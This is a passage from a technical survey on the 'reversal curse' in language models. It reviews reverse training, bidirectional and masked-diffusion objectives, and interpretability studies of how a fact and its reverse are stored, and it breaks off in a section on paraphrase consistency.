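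The sentence does not identify Alice's husband. Anyone who knew only that she had one could write it, and 100 such sentences would still be true if the couples were shuffled. Only the forward sentences pair Alice with Bob, so a model that answers the reverse question has to get the pairing from them.

But the sentence gives the model practice that forward-only training lacks. The repeated forward questions teach the model to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob. If its internal representations of the two become similar, training it to say "Alice" after "the wife of Alice's husband" is close to training it to say "Alice" after "the wife of Bob", which gives it indirect practice at the reverse question. This would also explain why the plain wording "The name of Alice is Alice" fails, since it involves neither a husband nor a wife. Ma and colleagues did not examine the model's representations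 to check this.

The added sentences therefore supply the reverse direction without stating the fact itself. This makes the result a real but narrow exception to the claim that a model must train on each reversed fact. Someone has to know in advance which relation people will ask about in reverse and write an odd sentence for every person involved. Ordinary text contains few such sentences.

"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is equally probable whichever man Alice married, so a Bayesian predictor that saw this sentence would not change its probabilities for the possible husbands. Yet adding sentences of this kind to the training data raised Llama's share of correct answers from almost none to about half, which is further evidence that training steps are not Bayesian updates.

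### Objective, data or optimizer

Ma and colleagues challenge the view that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of autoregressive models, and they seem to be right about this. The next-token objective allows a model to store a fact in only one direction but doesn't require it. In the four-token example, any scores in row B1 would give the same training loss, including scores that predict A1 perfectly.

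When the training data contains only forward sentences, the answer to a reverse question depends on the optimizer and how the model's weights are arranged. Gradient descent leaves the reverse link at zero when nothing in the training data connects it to a larger pattern. The same optimizer fills in the link once the identity sentences are present and the model stores its weights as a product, so the optimizer alone does not explain one-way storage. It is best understood as the default result of combining an objective that does not depend on the reverse answer, text that states the fact in one order, and an optimizer that adds no more structure than fitting the text requires.

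Changing the training objective can also help. For example, the masked diffusion models that Jeon and colleagues analyse learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. Masked diffusion training and the identity bridge both train the model to predict the source as well as the target, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary for reversal.

The proofs cover one-layer models with simplified attention and convenient embeddings, so they can't establish that this is why large models fail. They do show that the failure needs no special explanation, such as a lack of capacity or a misunderstanding of the word "is". The theory also suggests why models generalise so unevenly. The optimizer's preference for small weights works somewhat like a Bayesian prior, since it determines what a model concludes about things the training text doesn't state. But the preference is over weight matrices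 rather than possible worlds, so it can lead a model to infer someone's taste in music from the sport they play, yet leave it unable to name Bob's wife after it has learned that Alice's husband is Bob.

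## Training changes that make reversal work

If models fail on reverse questions because ordinary training never makes them predict the source from the target, training them to make that prediction should fix the failure. Researchers have tested this by rearranging the training text and by changing which words the model has to predict.

### Reversed text with names kept intact

Golovneva and colleagues changed only the text, training models on each document twice, once as written and once with its word order reversed. The model still predicts from left to right, but if a sentence begins with "Cruise" and ends with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has to predict the actor's name after his mother's in the reversed copy.

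Reversing the order of all the words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". One version of the method therefore uses software to find names and keeps the words within each name in their original order. Another cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses only the order of the chunks.

The first test used pairs of made-up names. The training text stated every pair in forward order and half of them in reverse, and the test asked for the missing reversals. Ordinary training scored 0%. Reversing the word order of the text scored 95.8% when names had two words but 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text while keeping the words within each name in order scored 100% at every length.

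On the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, when a question listed all six details about a person, the model trained with intact names gave the full name 99.0% of the time, and the model trained on reversed words never did. When the question asked only for the last name, the scores were 0.3% with intact names and 99.3% with reversed words. Each model did well only when the answer began with the word that came straight after the details in its training text, which was the first name with intact names and the last name with reversed words.

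Neither model could name a person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the details together. The task is also harder because some people share a birth date.

They then fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on facts about invented celebrities. For name-first facts, reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 89.7% with intact names and 99.0% with random chunks. For description-first facts, where the reverse question asks for a description, it rose from 4.0% to only 6.0% with intact names, but to 70.0% with random chunks. The intact-name method scrambles the word order of a description, while a long enough chunk preserves it.

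### Why more text may not be enough

Golovneva and colleagues argue that training on more text won't make such methods unnecessary. More text would include more facts in both orders, but many facts would still appear only once or a few times, however much text a laboratory collects. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few items are very common and a great many are rare.

Suppose writers put the source first nine times out of ten. A fact mentioned fifty times then has about a 0.5% chance of never appearing in reverse order, but a fact mentioned five times has a 59% chance. Adding text gives some rare facts more mentions, but it also introduces new rare facts.

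However, if a fact is mentioned only once, a model may not learn it in either direction. The curse probably matters most for facts that are common enough to learn but nearly always appear in one order, such as song lyrics. GPT-4 could give the next line of the US national anthem but answered incorrectly when asked for a preceding one.

Golovneva and colleagues also tested reverse training in pre-training, using two models with 1.4 billion weights each. They trained one on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. They used the same computing power to train the other on half as much text in both directions, keeping names intact in 5% of the reversed text. Given a celebrity's parent, the model trained in both directions named the celebrity on the first attempt 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the other model. These scores are too low to show that the method solves the problem for real facts.

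The second model averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, against 49.4% for the first. A model trained on the same smaller amount of text, but only in the forward direction, scored 47.5%, so the loss seems to come from using less text rather than from reversing it.

### Prediction from both sides

Lv and colleagues kept the text in its original order and changed the training objective. They used GLM, a family of models pre-trained by blank infilling, in which the model fills in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. GLM can also train on next-token prediction, so they could fine-tune the same model with either objective on the same celebrity examples that put the name first. They also devised BICO, a fine-tuning method that adapts Llama to a similar task.

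| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |
| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The GLM rows are the best evidence that the training objective matters, because they compare objectives on the same model and the same facts. The BICO results show that the benefit doesn't depend on pre-training with blank infilling.

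BICO hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from both earlier and later tokens. Llama has never learned to use later tokens, so BICO treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. Half of the training steps still use next-token prediction so that the model keeps its ability to continue text. At test time, the model generates from left to right.

BICO did not work on description-first facts. It made the right description more probable, but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because models learn in pre-training that one person can be described in many ways. Random-chunk reversal reached 70% on description-first facts, so this obstacle can be overcome.

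Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) also propose masked fine-tuning for ordinary autoregressive models, in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*.

### The factorization account

Kitouni and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a more general failure. By the chain rule, the order of factorization should make no difference. Let $\sigma_0$ be the order a model trains on and $\sigma$ some other order of the same tokens. The model has the "factorization curse" if, for some $\sigma$,

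$$\prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}),$$

where $x_{\sigma(<t)}$ stands for the tokens that come earlier in the order $\sigma$. Even ten tokens have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and left-to-right training covers one of them.

Their remedy is to train on all orders equally. For a text of two tokens, this means maximising

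$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(x_1) + \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(x_2) + \log p(x_1 \mid x_2)\big].$$

Left-to-right training does not reward a model for predicting an earlier token from a later one. Uniform-rate masking adds this reward by training the model to fill in hidden tokens, with the share of hidden tokens varying at random between none and all.

Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share of tokens, often 15%. The chance of hiding all four tokens of a name is then $0.15^4$, or about 0.05%, so part of the name is nearly always visible when the model predicts the rest. If the rate varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance is one in five. For a ten-token description, the chance is about one in 170 million at the fixed rate and one in eleven at the varying rate. This may partly explain why BICO failed on descriptions, although its success with names shows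 that a fixed rate can work for short answers.

On a toy task with invented pairs, a model trained with uniform-rate masking scored 100% in both directions, while one trained with next-token prediction scored 100% forward and 0% in reverse. On 10,000 invented biographies, a model trained with uniform-rate masking recovered 68% of full names from a birth date alone. Reverse training had scored almost zero on this kind of question, but in a test with ten times as many people. Masking sometimes hides the name and most other details while leaving the birth date visible, so the model practices predicting the name from little more than the birth date.

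Kitouni and colleagues also built WikiReversal, a test based on real Wikipedia passages. One passage names the financier Agostino Magliani before his birthplace, Laurino. The forward question is where he was born, and the reverse question is who was born in Laurino. Models trained on all the passages and 80% of the questions, and were tested on the remaining 20%.

After fine-tuning, the pre-trained model Mistral 7B scored 21% on forward questions, but its reverse score was 5.2%, about the same as at the start of fine-tuning. In small models trained from scratch on realistic text, uniform-rate masking raised the reverse score to 7.9%, from 4.3% with next-token prediction, but lowered the forward score from 14% to 11%.

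The difference was much larger when the training questions could include the opposite version of a test question. For example, a model might train on the question of where Magliani was born, along with its answer, and later be asked who was born in Laurino. Reverse accuracy was 46% with uniform-rate masking and 6.2% with next-token prediction. Models seem to learn a fact in both directions much more easily from a short question and answer than from a longer passage.

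Training on many orders is also slow. The small WikiReversal models went through the data 1,500 times. On the biographies, reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had levelled off.

### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion trains full-scale language models with uniform-rate masking. The resulting model writes an answer by starting with a row of hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens.

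Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. It gave the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.9% and 38.0%. Nie and colleagues conclude that LLaDA effectively breaks the reversal curse, but the gap between its scores is small mainly because its forward score is low. Its 4.4-point lead over Qwen in reverse could be due to chance with a sample of this size. The models also trained on different text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

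Jeon and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning several models on the same forward-only facts. On T-REx, a dataset of facts about named entities, the diffusion model LLaDA answered 81.5% of reverse questions correctly, while three autoregressive models scored below 3%. Dream, another diffusion model, scored 35.0%. Its developers started from an autoregressive model, which may have left it with some left-to-right bias. On reverse questions about parents and children, the two diffusion models scored between 44% and 54%, and the best autoregressive model scored 15.9%.

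Diffusion models still have the reversal curse, but in a much weaker form. *DiffER* (2026) proposes a further remedy specifically for them.

### Why masking is not the whole explanation

Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in the usual explanation for why random masking helps with reversal, which is that it trains a model to predict in both directions. When masking hides A in "A is B", the model must predict A from "____ is B". The reverse question is "B is ____". Both require the model to get A from B, but the blank comes before B in the first and after it in the second, so the training objective alone does not explain why learning the first should help with the second. The factorization account doesn't explain this either, because changing the order in which the model predicts tokens leaves each token in its original place in the text.

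Their explanation comes from a one-layer transformer. When the model fills in a blank at position $i$, a visible token B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for A. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, wherever B appears. The number $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank gives to B, and it depends on their positions. The two separate in this way because most modern models use information about position only to calculate attention.

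The argument has three steps:

1. Training on "____ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$ and lowers the corresponding number for every other answer. The reverse question uses the same $Y_{A,B}$. In the four-token table, this corresponds to training row B1.
2. The stored link helps only if the blank also attends to B when B comes first. Most current models encode position by rotating the vectors used to calculate attention, a method known as RoPE, and swapping the order reverses the rotation. The attention scores in the two arrangements still have an expected correlation of at least 0.337 when B is equally far from the blank in both, for distances up to 50 tokens. This result assumes a statistical pattern in the vectors that may not hold in real models.
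3. A small training step on the stored links that makes A more probable in "____ is B" therefore also makes it more probable in "B is ____".

The third step follows from a short calculation. Let $\mathbf{p}_{\text{fwd}}$ and $\mathbf{p}_{\text{rev}}$ be the model's probabilities for all possible answers in the two cases, and let $\mathbf{e}_A$ give probability 1 to A. The product of the two gradients is

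$$\alpha^{\text{fwd}}_B\,\alpha^{\text{rev}}_B\,\big\langle \mathbf{p}_{\text{fwd}} - \mathbf{e}_A,\; \mathbf{p}_{\text{rev}} - \mathbf{e}_A \big\rangle > 0.$$

Both differences are negative for A and positive for every other answer, so their product is positive. The sign gives the direction of the effect for a small step, but it does not predict the model's final accuracy.

Jeon and colleagues tested the account by changing only how one-layer models encode position. Each training sequence contained a lowercase letter followed by its capital, with filler in the other places. The test put the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter. With ten-token sequences, every version scored above 98% in the trained order, but the reverse scores differed greatly:

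- Learned absolute positions, which mix position into what each token contributes, gave 11.5%.
- RoPE gave 43.1%.
- ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance, gave 99.8%.

All three versions used the same masking objective, so the objective can't account for the differences. The result may help explain BICO's success, because BICO is designed to treat earlier and later tokens alike. LLaDA showed the correlated attention and aligned gradients that the theory predicts, but this does not prove that the same mechanism causes reversal in a model with many layers.

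### Cost and use in practice

Masked diffusion may require much more computing power than next-token training. Nie and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it takes 16 times as much to fit text equally well, though they doubt that how well a model fits text is a fair basis for comparison. An October 2026 paper, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, re-examines the estimate.

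*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that when text is scarce, autoregressive models do better with little computing power, but diffusion models overtake them with enough training on the same text. Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for up to 100 passes in diffusion models, compared with about four in autoregressive ones. Diffusion models see the tokens in different orders, which helps explain the difference.

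In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe scaling diffusion models to 100 billion weights at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. But autoregressive models still dominate the field, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026).

Laboratories seldom publish their full training methods, so it is unclear whether any of them uses reversed text or masked fine-tuning in its deployed autoregressive models. Calderon and colleagues tested thirteen models on real facts. If any of those models had such training, it did not close the gap, except perhaps in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

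### Learning to reverse or learning each reversal

A model could pass a reversal test because it has learned that relations have inverses, or because it was trained to make the reverse prediction for each fact. Lv and colleagues argue that methods that add reversed text do only the second, encouraging a model to memorise reversed data. The biography results support this criticism, since the models in those tests could produce only the part of the name that came next in their training text.

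But the GLM results suggest that the criticism also applies to bidirectional training. GLM had been pre-trained extensively to predict text from the context on both sides. If this had taught it to reverse facts in general, it should have been able to reverse new facts however it learned them, but it scored 0% when it learned them through next-token prediction. The bidirectional objective helped only when it was used to train the model on the new facts.

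In Lv and colleagues' own work, the best evidence that BICO gives a model a broader skill is a small gain on reversed maths problems. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on ordinary maths problems, then tested it on problems that state the answer and ask for one of the original quantities. The model scored 6.53% when trained with BICO and 5.33% with next-token training.

To reverse facts correctly, a model must also learn when not to swap two names. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities joined by a one-way relation. A model trained on text with the entities reversed confused the two directions in 44% of cases. The errors disappeared when markers set the reversed text apart, and uniform-rate masking avoided them without markers. Masking therefore does more than make every association symmetric, at least when the training data includes examples of questions in both directions.

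Jeon and colleagues say their theory does not show that a model derives the meaning of an inverse relation. In their one-layer model, the links from B to A and from A to B are still separate numbers, $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$. Masked training strengthens both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, whereas a Bayesian predictor would not need practice in both directions.

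## What model internals show about how a fact is stored

A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions could be using one record of the fact or two. Its answers alone rarely show which, because two records that agree give the same answers as one. But if the model has a single record of who directed "A Journey Through Time", changing that record should alter its answers about both the film and its director, Daphne Barrington. Researchers have looked for such a record by editing facts inside models, by tracing answers back to training texts, and by comparing the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a text) that forward and reverse questions produce.

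### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Much of this work builds on a proposal that Mor Geva and colleagues made in 2021 about feed-forward layers, which contain most of a transformer's weights. Unlike attention, a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Leaving out constant terms, it turns a vector $x$ into

$$\sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Geva and colleagues interpret each $k_i$ as a key and each $v_i$ as the value stored under it. The function $\phi$ gives a value more weight when $x$ matches its key. For example, one key might match text about Daphne Barrington, and its value might make the title of her film more probable.

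A memory of this kind works in one direction. The vector for the film's title need not match the key for Daphne, so going from the film to the director requires a separate key and value. This is essentially the look-up table that Neel Nanda described when discussing the reversal curse.

### Edits that change one direction

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used the key-value picture to change individual facts in GPT models, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method, ROME, treats the matrix of values in one feed-forward layer, $W$, as the store. Let $k$ be the pattern of activations that the name "Eiffel Tower" produces there, and let $v$ be a vector that leads the model to output "Rome". The method replaces $W$ with

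$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,u^\top, \qquad u^\top k = 1,$$

so that $W'k = v$. For any other pattern $k'$, the output changes in proportion to $u^\top k'$, and the method chooses $u$ to keep this small on ordinary text. A question about which famous tower stands in Rome produces a different pattern, so the edit barely affects it.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews later tests of editing methods, including one that Jacques Thibodeau published in 2022. Researchers had to edit each direction of a fact explicitly to change both.

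We would expect this if models kept two records, but it is weak evidence by itself. ROME makes its change where the model processes the subject's name. If the model had a single record of the tower's location somewhere else, the edit could override the answer to the forward question without changing that record.

### How influence functions trace an answer to its training text

Influence functions apply to the training process instead of the finished model. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given text. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

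Let $f$ be the log-probability of an answer given a prompt, and let $\mathcal{L}(z)$ be the model's loss on a training text $z$. The influence of $z$ on the answer is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Training on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$, and moving them in the direction $\nabla f$ makes the answer more probable, so the influence is large when the two directions line up. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and dividing by it reduces the contribution of changes that would make the model's other predictions much worse. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would raise the answer's log-probability by about 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

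Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it in several ways:

- The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it normally hasn't. They replaced $H$ with a related matrix that does not need this assumption, so their estimates describe small changes around the final weights.
- The replacement matrix still has a row for every weight. They treated the layers as independent and built each layer's part of the matrix from much smaller ones, a technique called EK-FAC.
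- They included only the feed-forward weights and held attention and the embeddings fixed.
- They searched at least 10 million training sequences in most experiments, which is only a fraction of the training text.

They tested the estimates against a direct calculation of the quantity the method approximates, using small networks and a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method. They did not compare the estimates with the results of retraining, which would have taken too much computation.

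A similar experiment to the one with the invented president Zorald Pfaff used an invented substance, gleem, "composed of hydrogenium and oxium". Sentences that named the ingredients before the substance had less influence, and deleting the word "gleem" from them made essentially no difference. The order effect also appeared in translation, so it isn't limited to single facts. For a prompt that asked for an English passage to be translated into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English followed by Mandarin. Swapping the order of the two languages generally reduced a text's influence at least tenfold. In one case the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, and a version with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020.

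Grosse and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse arises because a transformer starts processing the words it has read in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. When it trains on "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers represent Washington's name and the upper layers predict the office. To answer the reverse question, the lower layers must represent the office and the upper layers must predict the name. The layers do not share weights, so updating one set does not directly change the other.

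This method could miss a model that learned to reverse facts by reorganising its internal representations during training, or one that stored the link in its attention layers.

### Masked training and two entries per fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models that could already answer reverse questions. They used two forms of masked training, one of which was ordinary masked language modelling. The other gave a left-to-right model a copy of each statement with words hidden, then trained it to produce the complete statement.

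They trained small models from scratch on invented symbols. For the other datasets, they fine-tuned BERT-Large, a masked model with 340 million weights, and Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model. The test used facts that had appeared only in the forward direction.

| Dataset | Masked model | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Either, if training never hid the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
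| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that reverse accuracy disappeared when the models never had to predict the source, even though they still saw it in every statement and training still hid the relation and the target. A further test found the same pattern in forward recall. A masked model couldn't supply the target in the original order when training had always left the target visible. This fits the one-layer theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which training strengthens the link from B to A only when A is the hidden word.

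On the invented symbols, hiding only the source was enough for the left-to-right model, but the masked model had to be trained to predict both the source and the target.

Successful models had also learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that, judging by behaviour alone, one could say the masked model had properly learned the reverse fact.

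The researchers looked for a record shared by the forward and reverse questions by measuring activations in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model must answer. In the key-value picture, these activations show which keys a question matched, so two questions that use the same record should match many of the same keys. Across 20 facts, the forward and reverse activations were far apart in both kinds of model. In the masked model, they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts.

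The representations of a fact and its reverse could be far apart but still have a regular relationship, for example if adding the same vector turned any forward fact into its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the activations for a reverse fact from those for the forward one, then training a linear probe (a simple classifier) to distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. For the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs that shared a source. They conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry.

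Twenty facts is a small sample, and the two analyses conflict on how the models organise them. The distances suggest that the left-to-right model groups facts by source more strongly, while the paper concludes that the masked model does. The questions also differ in both the name the model reads and the name it must produce, so some distance between their activations is inevitable. Comparing that distance with the distance to unrelated facts partly corrects for this. The measurements cover only feed-forward layers, and the probe could detect only linear patterns, so the experiment could have missed a shared record stored elsewhere or in another form.

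### The binding hypothesis

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a reason models would keep separate entries. The binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience, is how a brain combines information from different places into one whole. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and later about the centre of the French Revolution connects both descriptions to Paris. Wang and Sun suspect that transformers fail to make this kind of connection when an entity changes roles. They think a model represents Mary Stone one way when it reads her name as the subject of a sentence and another way when it predicts her name as the object. They call this inconsistency, and it closely resembles the mechanism Grosse and colleagues suggested in 2023.

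They also blame what they call entanglement, which is interference between different entities during training. Suppose a feed-forward layer forms the vectors for two people, $a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ and $b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the activations that their names produce. Both use the same values $v_i$. If a training step of size $\eta$ adjusts those values, the change in $a$ is

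$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the change intended for $a$. The second is a change intended for $b$, and its size depends on how much the two patterns overlap. If each pattern has length 1 and their overlap is 0.5, then $a$ receives half of every change intended for $b$. People with similar names tend to have overlapping patterns, so learning about Mary Stone could disturb what the model stores about Mary Stein.

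To test whether transformers can learn reversal without these obstacles, Wang and Sun represented every entity and relation with its own vector instead of a name. The training data gave facts about one set of entities in both directions, and each fact about another set in only one direction, chosen at random. They then tested the models on the missing directions and scored them by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking. A model scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. Ordinary transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98.

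In this set-up, an entity has the same vector whether the model reads it or predicts it. Training that makes Mary a more probable answer to a question about Tom's wife can work partly by changing Mary's vector, and the model will use the changed vector when it next reads about Mary. This probably gives the model a way to learn the reverse fact from the forward one. The theorems that derive the reversal curse from asymmetric weights rule this out by keeping the embeddings fixed.

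The positive result is hard to reconcile with the experiments on latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues also trained small transformers on short strings of invented symbols, but found almost no reversal. Wang and Sun reported the best score on the test facts from any point in training, which biases their figures somewhat upward, but that alone can't explain a difference between nearly zero and more than 0.8. They trained for 3 million steps, and the length of training may matter, but neither study settles the question.

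Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, with ten entities sharing each first name and ten sharing each last name. Ordinary next-token models now scored 0.0% on the reverse questions, regardless of their depth or whether their input and output tokens shared embeddings. Shared embeddings evidently don't help much when the model has to combine several tokens to identify an entity.

### A design that binds both roles

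The remedy that Wang and Sun tested is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts an internal representation of what comes next instead of the next token. Their model works in three steps:

1. A recognition module converts each entity's name into a single vector.
2. A semantic module takes the subject's vector and the relation and outputs a predicted vector for the object.
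3. Training moves the prediction closer to the vector that the recognition module produces from the object's name, and further from the vectors of other entities in the batch.

The same module therefore represents Mary Stone whether she is the subject or the answer. With one layer in each module, the model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86 on reverse questions. The training data never included the reverse of a test fact, and training did not use hidden words or reversed text. The data did include facts about many other entities in both directions, which is evidence that the relations have inverses. The training data for the next-token models that failed also included such evidence.

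Performance fell as the model became deeper, down to 0.23 with three recognition layers and eighteen semantic ones. It also fell when more entities shared a name. Wang and Sun take both results as signs of entanglement. To reduce it, they added a memory layer, a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units, so the units for different names hardly overlap. This greatly improved reversal. Widening the ordinary layers, with almost the same number of weights as the memory layer, helped only a little. But a next-token model with a memory layer still failed, which suggests inconsistency is the bigger obstacle.

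Reversal also let the model combine facts it had learned separately. After learning facts such as X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it could often infer that Z equals 8. Next-token models failed at this. In larger puzzles of about 400 to 6,500 facts, the JEPA model did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. The JEPA model had an advantage because it had trained on many deductions of the same form. Even so, it could often combine evidence from separate training texts, as a Bayesian predictor would, and next-token models often fail to do this.

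Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built much of the solution into the model by hand. They had to tell the model where each entity's name ended, and the memory layer works only if each name refers to one entity and each entity has one name. The second condition often fails in real text, where the same person can be "Mary Stone", "Tom's wife" or "she".

### Ordinary transformers that learned to reverse

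Kim and colleagues got transformers to infer reversed facts without changing the architecture or the next-token objective. They trained models with 206 million weights from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half the families, the training text stated all the relations. For the rest, it left out every statement of who someone's father or mother was, so the model had to infer these from facts such as who someone's son was.

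All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with weight decay below 1.0 consistently did badly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models still failed, but others were almost always right. Everyone in a family had the same middle and last name, so a model could narrow the answer to three people without using the stated facts, but that alone was not enough for a near-perfect score. Weight decay is commonly set around 0.1, which may be one reason other experiments seldom produce models that get the missing facts right.

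Kim and colleagues then looked for a structure that could serve both directions. For each relation $r$, they fitted a matrix $M_r$ to the model's vectors for the subject $s$ and the object $o$, so that $s^\top M_r\, o$ was close to 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones. This is called a bilinear structure. Since

$$s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s,$$

the matrix for "husband" also gives the inverse relation, "wife", when one swaps its rows and columns. In a model that could reverse, this kind of probe identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, against 33% for guessing within the family. The swapped matrices also predicted the inverse relations well. In a model that couldn't reverse, neither test found much.

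A probe shows that information is present in a certain form, but not that the model uses it. Editing is a better test of use. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a single feed-forward layer to change who a woman in the data was married to, then asked about the new husband's wife and children. Models that could reverse facts and models that couldn't both learned the new husband almost perfectly. The change usually carried over to the related facts in models that could reverse, but almost never in the others.

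These results also weaken the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues' linear probe, which looked for a recognisable difference between a fact and its reverse. Kim and colleagues tested for a similar pattern, in which a relation adds the same vector to every subject, and mostly found none, even in a model that could reverse facts. Their test used vectors for people rather than whole facts, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, their result shows that a model can connect the two directions of a fact without the constant offset that researchers often look for.

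### Whether separate storage is inevitable

Wang and Sun argue that training on reversed text or with masked objectives sidesteps the reversal curse, because the model still doesn't store the two directions of a fact as one integrated piece. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of this separate storage inside their masked models. They recommend designing models that couple the two directions, which Wang and Sun's design is meant to do.

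These studies differ on what reversal requires. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that a model must practise predicting the source of a fact, and they see a "bleak outlook" for such generalisation in current architectures. But neither the JEPA model nor the transformers that Kim and colleagues trained practised the reverse of their test facts. The conclusion of Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore applies to the models and training settings they used, which resemble those in common use, but not to all models.

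Wang and Sun built their model so that each entity has one representation, but they only inferred from its answers that it stores each fact once. The inference is good enough for most purposes, because the forward training text changed the reverse answer, which is what coherence over claims requires. Only Kim and colleagues both looked inside a model for a shared structure and checked that changing one direction also changed the other.

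Models trained in the usual way therefore store the two directions of a fact separately, but learned prediction does not require this. The exceptions all come from small models trained on tidy artificial data, with at most a few relations and many examples of each in both directions. Kim and colleagues do not know whether large pre-trained models contain similar structures, and they think different kinds of knowledge may take different forms.

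Older editing experiments give some evidence that large models don't store most facts in a structure that serves both directions. When Kim and colleagues' models had such a structure, a simple edit to a fact also changed its reverse. If large models stored most facts that way, some of the many edits that researchers have made to pre-trained models should also have changed the reverse facts, but they generally didn't. This counts against Calderon and colleagues' view that deployed models associate facts in both directions and only fail to recall them. However, the editing methods and the models differ, so a fairer test would repeat Kim and colleagues' edit on a large open model, using facts that it already answers correctly in both directions.

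## Answers that change with wording or order

A model openly contradicts itself when it gives different answers to two wordings of the same question. Forward and reverse questions about one fact have different answers, so a model can get only one of them right without openly contradicting itself.

### Measuring paraphrase consistency

The usual way to measure this comes from ParaRel, a test set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. For example, "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y" both link a television series to its network. The test replaces X with a real series, such as *Homeland*, and the model chooses Y from a list of possible answers. The consistency measure uses only relations with a single right answer for each subject.

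For each fact, they compared the model's answers to every pair of wordings. A relation with $n$ wordings has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so eight wordings give 28. BERT-large, one of the better models of the time, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. It answered 48.1% of questions correctly in a standard wording, but gave the right answer in every wording for only 29.5% of facts.

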